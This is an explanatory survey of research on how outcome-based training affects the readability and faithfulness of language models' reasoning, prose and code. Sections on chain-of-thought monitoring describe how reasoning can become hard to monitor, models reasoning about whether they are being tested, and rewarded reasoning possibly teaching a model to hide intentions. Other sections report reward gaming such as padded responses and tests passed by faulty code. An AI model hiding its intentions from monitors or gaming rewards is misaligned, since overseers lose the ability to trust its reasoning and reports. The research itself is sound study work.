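Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that drift accompanies the learning of new behavior. The Qwen base model often solved the problem and then kept writing more questions, so the grader, which takes the last answer, marked it wrong. It scored 20%, but would have scored 61% if correct first answers had also counted. Much of its improvement to 79% could therefore come from learning to stop, which is a clear case of sharpening. Counting correct first answers raises the base score from 8% to 23% for Llama and from 3% to 12% for Gemma, so those models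 had more to learn.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one model, Qwen, with two others. Qwen also differed from them in size and pretraining, and it was much more accurate. Training the same model on tasks of varying novelty would be a better test.

The comparison also favors demonstrations, because the people who wrote GSM8K's solutions were told to explain their work, and models trained on those solutions learned an unusually clear style. Demonstrations written as private notes might have given a different result.

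The examples in the paper suggest the drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The outcome-trained Llama model wrote that the dog cost $100, although it reached the correct price of $70 for the grooming. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. A person can work out what both passages mean. Training on demonstrations didn't always produce sensible reasoning either, since a Gemma model trained that way wrote "15 - 15 = 5".

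The result for different seeds could mean that each outcome-trained model drifts in its own direction, as Sullivan and Koller believe. But models trained on the same demonstrations also copy a common style, which makes them easier for one another to read. The readers' ability matters too. The outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse at the task than their demonstration-trained counterparts, while the Qwen ones were better, and the readability scores follow the same order. Gaps of −0.15 for Llama, −0.14 for Gemma and +0.39 for Qwen remained after matching for accuracy, so the readers' ability is unlikely to fully explain the differences in readability.

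### Strange text in larger models

None of these small models wrote anything as strange as some passages from large ones. Sullivan and Koller quote some of GPT-5's reasoning, which includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". The broadest survey of such text is Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, but its results for DeepSeek-R1 have not held up.

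Jose gave R1 100 difficult science questions from GPQA, without the answer options, and had GPT-4o grade how illegible each chain of thought was. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist used the same code but ran R1 on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28. About a fifth of the original responses had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%.

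This convinced Jose that faulty server setups had contaminated the results. Much of R1's apparent gibberish therefore seems to have come from how a company ran the model rather than how DeepSeek trained it.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text in the reasoning was useful. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing it lowered accuracy considerably. This suggests that models can use text that people can't read, and Jose still thinks they do to some extent. But removing part of the reasoning also leaves the model to continue from a broken text, which could itself lower accuracy.

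Whether clear reasoning would have worked better is a separate question. On the questions where R1's original reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% when it ran on the other company's servers. Jose also drew 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. No one seems to have published a removal test on a model from 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models depend on any strange text they write.

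The evidence on OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss as a server fault. Researchers discuss it in the comments on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in some tests it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. One commenter, who had helped to analyze o3's reasoning, says that new terms and shifted meanings were already present before safety training, but that the repetitive nonsense came mostly from the safety training, which included demonstration training on the chain of thought. If so, demonstrations worsened the repetition, which was the most conspicuous problem.

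Later models' reasoning is not always clearer. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which another commenter quotes, reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That share is about 34 times as large but still small, and the foreign words often made sense in context.

A third commenter says the reasoning of models from other developers, including Gemini, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek, reads much more like ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3. The commenters disagree about whether the models simply kept a readable style they had before outcome training, or developers trained the reasoning directly to look readable. Anthropic did the latter until recently, and its later models learned from the earlier models' reasoning. Developers disclose too little to settle the matter, but under either explanation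 the readability did not come from the pass/fail reward.

### Reading reasoning to detect misbehavior

Some developers have people or other models read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. These monitors can easily notice a switch into another language and translate the text. A familiar word with a new meaning is more dangerous, because the sentence may still look normal. Monitors therefore need to test whether they can predict a model's actions from its reasoning, as Sullivan and Koller's readers did with answers, instead of relying on a score for fluent English. A second model from the same family may not interpret the reasoning reliably, although the evidence for that comes only from very small models.

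A model's reasoning can be readable and still hard to monitor. OpenAI reports that, late in outcome training, a model's elaborate reasoning about how it might be graded sometimes made it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the card's definition, which concerns how much incriminating information the reasoning contains, so a model could do badly on that measure while writing clear English.

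## Does the written reasoning still explain the answer?

Reasoning in clear English explains an answer only if its steps are correct, the model's answer depends on them, and a reader could reach the answer from them alone. The verifier passes any attempt at Beth's cookie problem that ends in 6, even if the reasoning fails one of these conditions. A rollout that adds 4 and 2 reaches 6 by faulty steps. A model that has memorized the problem could settle on 6 before writing anything and then write out the dozens method perfectly, but its answer wouldn't depend on those steps. The reasoning could also consist only of "work out the total number of cookies, then share them equally", which contains no mistake, but someone who hasn't seen the problem can't get 6 from it.

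### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, looked for faulty steps in the work of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. One version was trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Another was given only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in *STaR*. The researchers took the most common answer from 96 attempts at each test problem. For each version, human raters checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

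| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Demonstrations, then outcomes | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The two methods were almost equally accurate, but the outcome-trained model made faulty reasoning steps much more often. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model correctly multiplied 6 by 2, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

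The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The error rate was 4.8% after demonstrations and 7.9% after outcome training if we count only errors that both raters marked, and 18.0% and 31.7% if we count errors that either rater marked. The rate was higher after outcome training by both counts, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Outcome training after demonstrations barely changed the rate of faulty steps, so the gap seems to come more from the missing demonstrations than from outcome training damaging good reasoning.

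Sound steps don't always require someone to check them. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its training labels came only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with its own kind of label only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a network finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer for itself. When they used this reward model to select solutions for training, instead of checking the answers, the rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (In both cases the reward model also chose among the 96 attempts.)

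They warn that this may work only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, as in simple arithmetic. Harder mathematics may not meet that condition. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on one set of olympiad-level problems.

The DeepMind experiment compares two kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether outcome training makes a model's steps worse than they were before. Two small studies that trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO got conflicting results. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o look for errors in solutions with correct answers and found fewer after training, but GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026)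 rated 56% of the model's solutions as logically valid before outcome training and 40% after, but they looked at only 45 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

Palandye and colleagues also tried rewarding steps, by checking how many of the model's calculations matched those in the human solution. Accuracy was 63.7%, up from 53.8% with outcome training, but only 22% of the solutions were valid. The model wrote long chains that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Matching calculations, like checking answers, leaves out much of what makes an argument sound. When steps made up 90% of the reward and the answer 10%, accuracy was 61.1% and 60% of the solutions were valid.

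### Can people check the solutions?

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding only correct answers and applying a small KL penalty. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

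Length probably caused some of the difficulty, because the model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, which is a lot to read in 45 seconds. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct.

The researchers' remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In most of their experiments the verifier's pretraining had used roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round has three steps:

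1. The verifier learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should convince the verifier of a correct answer, and in the "sneaky" role of an incorrect one.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, which starts again from the original models.

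Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. The prover's reward is then

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer doesn't fit the role}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A helpful prover that gives a correct answer with unconvincing working earns −1, whereas a pass/fail reward would give the same solution full marks. The sneaky role is there to make the verifier harder to fool, since otherwise the prover could learn tricks that make any solution look convincing.

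By the last round, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's. But the game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

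Making solutions easier to check may not have to reduce accuracy if one model finds the answer and another explains it. Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for correctness alone, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% with translation, 57.0% without it, and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of translation, because their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap.

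They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. That seems plausible, because participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as less interpretable than summaries of it.

A translated solution may be enough for a student or a mathematician, because they can check each step without caring where it came from. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. The translator writes its explanation after the answer is fixed, so the steps in that explanation can't have produced the answer.

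### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure that dependence by interrupting the model. They cut its chain of thought off after the first $k$ tokens, make it answer immediately, and record $p_k$, the probability of the answer it gave after the full chain of $T$ tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these interrupted predictions and the final one:

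$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution describes a yes/no event, here whether the model gives that answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 0.69.

Suppose a model gives the answer "6 cookies" a probability of 0.2 during the first half of its reasoning and 0.9 from then on. Its CIR is 0.14. If the probability were already 0.85 at the start and stayed there until the last token, the CIR would be at most 0.003, because the reasoning would have hardly changed the probability.

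A low CIR doesn't always mean the reasoning was useless. If the same model went from 0.2 to 0.9 after a tenth of the text and spent the rest checking its work, its CIR would be only 0.03, even though the early calculation mattered a great deal.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is whether a reader can follow the chain of thought to the answer without seeing the question. A program deletes the final answer from the chain, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A vague plan scores 0 because the reader can't understand it without the question.

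Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct. A model that really gets 6 by adding 4 and 2 could score well on both, because its answer depends on that sum and any reader can repeat the addition.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Scores that started low tended to stay low. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

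On some tasks, the written reasoning almost disappeared. For a small sudoku, the trained model wrote only that it would fill in the missing numbers by following the rules. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on futoshiki, another number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

To test whether such text helped, the researchers trained the same model again with instructions to answer directly. Training with reasoning lowered average accuracy by about 5 percentage points on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but raised it by 18 points where either measure had ended higher. So the model seems to have stopped explaining its answers mainly on tasks it could learn to solve without written reasoning.

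If this account is right, the written reasoning should still explain the answer on problems where the model needs it. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% during outcome training, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR also ended high on more tasks in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, where it ended low on most tasks.

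However, better scores did not guarantee correct steps. One MATH problem is to find the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le-|x|+3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. The model's reasoning had become longer and more specific, and a reader could follow it to the right answer even though it described the wrong shape.

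*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's written reasoning can become more useful while the model relies on it less. The researchers trained models to write about a picture's quality and then score it, rewarding them when the score was close enough to the average human rating. They then replaced the model's text with text it had written about a different picture. The table gives the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings on one test set.

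| Model | Its own reasoning | Reasoning about another picture |
|---|---|---|
| 7B before outcome training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B after | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 32B before | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B after | 0.82 | 0.39 |

After training, the smaller model mostly ignored the false description and based its score on the picture. Its written reasoning had still improved. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88 when it used the trained model's text about the same picture.

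The swap test also measures how easily false text misleads a model, which isn't quite the same as whether the model needs its reasoning. Replacing the text with meaningless filler barely changed the scores, even before training. Ignoring a description of the wrong picture is also sensible. Still, someone reading the trained 7-billion-parameter model's comments on a picture can't assume that those comments determined the picture's score.

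### A few demonstrations first

If outcome training leaves the reasoning undecided, even a few examples beforehand might settle it. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including matrix rotation, counting bits and sudoku. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain its solutions as if teaching a student, and trained the 3-billion-parameter model on those explanations without the final answers. Outcome training followed. The approximate scores at the end were:

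| Expert traces before outcome training | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without traces but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with larger sets of traces. Reasoning had seemed pointless on these tasks, but the gain suggests that the model had been writing too little of it to benefit. Outcome training alone had only brought the model to the accuracy it could reach without working through the steps.

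Two or eight examples are too few to teach much about rotating matrices or solving sudoku. The model more likely learned from them what a worked solution looks like, and outcome training then reinforced the habit of writing one. Both measures kept rising during outcome training when it followed demonstrations, but fell when it didn't. The effect of pass/fail reward on explanations therefore depended on how the model wrote when training began.

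A strong model wrote the demonstrations in this experiment, under instructions to make every step easy to verify. Terse or careless traces might have taught the opposite habit. Some evidence suggests that answers also depend on the reasoning in models that learned from ordinary traces. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, small changes to the network's internal activity during the reasoning could reverse the final answer. The paper does not compare these models with models trained on outcomes alone.

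A task very different from puzzles gave a similar result. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the higher-scoring idea with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

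With outcome training alone, the model stopped reasoning partway through training and gave only its prediction, though it still received the small reward for correct formatting. The researchers added a penalty for responses under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty. The model then padded its responses by repeating three or four sentences. Its accuracy was 72.7%.

They then started again with a short round of demonstrations, drawn from 170 pairs of ideas where a published paper had explained why one method beat the other. After the same kind of outcome training, the model wrote coherent arguments and scored 71.4%. The difference in accuracy was 12 of the 869 test pairs.

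Demonstrations didn't always preserve the reasoning. When the researchers followed the same demonstrations with Dr. GRPO, a different variant of GRPO, accuracy was again 71.4%, but the model's arguments got shorter during training. In some of them, the model claimed that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

The most accurate model on the main test, at 77.1%, was trained to output only the label and wrote no reasoning, so this looks like another task where a model can do well without explaining itself. On ideas from outside language processing, the models first trained on demonstrations of reasoning scored 48% to 49%, slightly better than the label-only model's 46%. Mule and colleagues judged coherence by reading the outputs and didn't test whether the predictions depended on the arguments. A model could still have chosen an idea first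 and then written a plausible case for it.

### Paying for clear reasoning

Demonstrations need a person or a stronger model to write them. Yu and colleagues found that they could instead add one of their own measures to the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, a correct answer receives a reward of 2 if a reader can follow its reasoning and 1 if its plan is empty. GRPO therefore reinforces the first more strongly than the second, though both answers are correct. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

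The extra reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, so it did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero. Demonstrations can provide a missing method as well as a style. The reward also favored concrete steps and explicit calculations at the expense of varied wording, whereas demonstrations had improved all three. Computing SR made training more expensive because every rollout had to be sent to another model, so the researchers cut rollouts per problem from eight to four.

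Rewarding SR also creates a loophole, because a model could copy the question into its reasoning so that the reader no longer needs to see it separately. To check for this, the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question from the reasoning and measured SR again. The improvement remained, so copying can't fully explain it.

A more serious gap is that neither reward requires the steps to be correct. One model trained with the SR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated 10 swaps for each of two options, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two were equal. A reader can see where this goes wrong, which is an improvement on an empty plan, but it's still bad reasoning. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly by penalizing individual steps that the available information doesn't support,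 and reports fewer made-up claims with no loss of accuracy.

All of these rewards train the chain of thought itself, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to hide its intentions. Rewarding reasoning that looks sound gives the model an incentive to leave out whatever would look bad. CIR gives some protection because it tests whether the text affects the answer, but a model can rely on every step it writes and still omit a step that would look bad.

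## Do text, code and proofs get harder for people to read?

Most users read a model's replies, its code and sometimes its proofs, but never its chain of thought. By 2026, many felt that the replies had become harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, suspect that outcome training is partly responsible, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the answer.

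The study uses text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models at different stages of training. Twelve of the models chatted with a simulated user about ten everyday topics, such as taking up the guitar at 40. The nine larger models also fixed bugs in five software projects and answered questions about the fixes. The study covers those answers but not the code. All 14 models wrote essays for seven school assignments.

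### Features that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading.

| Feature | Example from a model | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Unusual word order, with no word to mark the new clause |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
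| Lifeless subject with a verb that needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and verb don't seem to match |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It can be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long gap between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
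| Word pairs missing from a large sample of human text | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

The last example means that every test failed on the old code, as it should have. Claude Opus 5 used the construction four times in one conversation.

Clark and colleagues did not have people read the texts, so their study measures likely causes of difficulty, not comprehension. One instance of a feature does little harm. For example, "the job you hate" is ordinary English. Readers are more likely to struggle when a sentence combines several of these features or a model uses them constantly.

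All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than people did. This comparison covers only essays, because the study has no human figures for those features in chat or coding. The human essays came from American students in grades 6 to 12, and professional writers might also use more rare word combinations than these students. Most of the models also used longer gaps, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more clauses without "that". The study compared chat with film and television subtitles, which rarely need terms like "money market funds", so some of the difference may come from the subject matter.

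To hold the subject matter constant, the researchers had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where another phrasing was available. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the larger models in all three kinds of text. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly became less common too. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out an optional word. The effects were smaller in the essays, where the gaps between related words didn't shrink at all.

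Translation programs tend to use common phrasings, so they would probably remove some rare word pairs from any distinctive writer's prose. But the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model changed little, so translation alone can't explain the results for the larger models.

Within the Olmo 3 family, the effect grew from the base model to the Instruct model to the Think model, where it was as large as in the frontier models. More reasoning training may make prose harder to read, but Instruct and Think also learned from demonstrations and preference pairs, which could explain the increase too. Think, for example, may have copied the style of its two teacher models. The RL-Zero models would provide a better test, but Clark and colleagues didn't include them.

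### What a price on length does to grammar

Clark and colleagues propose that models learn to compress. Long contexts are expensive, and a model that solves problems in fewer tokens has an advantage, even if people find the result dense. To test this, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was

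$$R(x,y)=c(x,y)\,f(y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 otherwise, $f$ is defined the same way for formatting, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token. Most events had two correct descriptions that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

Without a KL penalty, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time in every run with a length penalty, even at 0.01 per token. People decide whether to include "that" based on context, and tend to keep it when the words after it are hard to predict.

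When extra tokens carried no penalty, some runs ended up always using the short version and others never did, depending on the random seed. The winner also depended on chance in Lochab and colleagues' softmax table.

A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ limits the shift. If the short version saves $\Delta$ tokens, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

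Suppose the starting model uses the long and short versions equally often, and the short one saves one token. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in the experiment, the short version's share would rise to 56% with a penalty of 0.01 per token, 68% with 0.03 and 92% with 0.1. The trained models' preference for the short version also rose gradually when the researchers included the penalty.

A small length penalty could matter more under ordinary GRPO than it did here, because Clark and colleagues left out the step that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group are correct, but half are one token longer. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the rewards differ by only 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had been wrong.

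The habit partly spread to constructions the model hadn't practiced. The model also began to drop "that" from phrases like "was sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related choices, only one changed, and only without the KL penalty. In that case, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house".

The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar, but weaker evidence that outcome training alone does. The runs without this penalty resemble plain pass/fail training, and they showed no consistent preference for compressed sentences. The task also required the model to include every phrase from the description, so it could save tokens only by tightening the wording. In ordinary use, a model can also shorten an answer by leaving out unimportant points, which makes it easier to read.

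Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5 recommends the second way of being brief. It suggests telling the model to drop details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next, and not to compress its sentences into fragments, abbreviations, chains of arrows or jargon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes a model trained to include only the context the task needs. A penalty that only counts tokens can't distinguish between the two.

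Prose can be dense without being short, so compression doesn't fully explain why it becomes hard to read. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the hard-to-check solutions had become longer. Clark and colleagues ran five coding sessions with Opus 5, and three stopped early because its replies had reached the limit of 8,000 tokens. No other model reached that limit.

### Writing for other models

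Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, posted another explanation in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (凤凰网, 2026). After Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic focused more on mathematics and code. It also trained its models heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considers the main cause of the odd style some users call "Claudeish". A language model can process much more of a text at once than a person can, so an explanation that suits a model may be far too dense for a person.

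According to Kernion, some rewards, unlike a pass/fail reward, favor explanations that a reader can understand, but the reader is another model. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that solutions written for a verifier as large as the prover were hard for people to follow. But Kernion is describing his own company's training, and his account includes no measurements.

Kernion proposes rewarding brief, readable explanations more as training on mathematics and code grows. He says Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5, though he doesn't claim it writes better than Opus 4.6.

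Clark and colleagues' measurements support his claim of an improvement. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that slow readers down. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, also found an improvement. Graphite had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics and compared them with human articles from before ChatGPT. Its main score measures how much the overall word frequencies differ from those in the human articles. The score fell 19% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, from 0.064 to 0.052, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). But GPT-6 Astra scored 8% higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

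Word frequencies are a poor measure of how easily people can read a text. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 used "dependable" 23 times as often as people did, which may be tiresome but doesn't make a text hard to understand. Graphite's score for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, is more relevant to the complaint about readability. It fell by 37% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, to about 1.6 times the human level. Astra's score was lower still, at 1.2 times, even though its word frequencies had moved further from human ones. Opus 5 assigned all these scores, including its own, so they depend on one model's judgment of style.

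### Damage or neglect?

Early in 2026, a developer told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected other things.

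If OpenAI spent too little time on prose, it could add writing training without changing anything else. But if rewards for mathematics and code make prose worse, as Kernion believes, developers have to keep counteracting that effect. In a call for startups reprinted in Fogarty's *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* (2026), the investment firm Y Combinator likewise asserts that the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style, but it offers no data.

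Rewards unrelated to correctness can spoil prose too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. Responses in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

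The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI, the answers rewarded in reinforcement learning mentioned goblins more often, and some model-written answers later became demonstrations for training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's explanation does not involve a verifier for mathematics or code.

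Preference training could also make prose harder to read. Clark and colleagues cite research linking human feedback to the overuse of particular words. But they also cite a finding that preference training encourages longer answers, so they think outcome training is the more likely source of compressed prose.

To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to test a frontier model repeatedly during training, or train copies that differ in only one stage. Clark and colleagues say this wasn't feasible at scale, and no public experiment appears to have isolated the effect of outcome training on a frontier model's prose. The improvement in Opus 5.5 shows, though, that a model's style can change considerably between two releases.

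### Code that passes its tests

Programmers also have to read what models write. Before maintainers add a change to a shared project, they check that it works and that other people can understand and modify it. Automated tests check only whether the change works, and not always completely.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the difference. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of the widely used Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which came from models. Of the models' changes, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software.

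Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them, so METR divided the models' results by that figure. For example, if maintainers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automated tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

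The reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality:** the change was too wordy, had poor style or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** it solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** it didn't properly solve the problem, although it passed the tests.

Only the first reason concerns readability. The other two mean that the tests missed a fault, so METR's overall figure doesn't measure the share of passing code that people can't understand. Successive models also improved in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had similar acceptance rates, but Opus 4 failed the tests less often and was more often rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 had noticeably more quality problems than the Claude models.

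METR warns against treating the results as a limit on what models can do. Each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, which human programmers normally can, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests with a change, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to models from late 2026.

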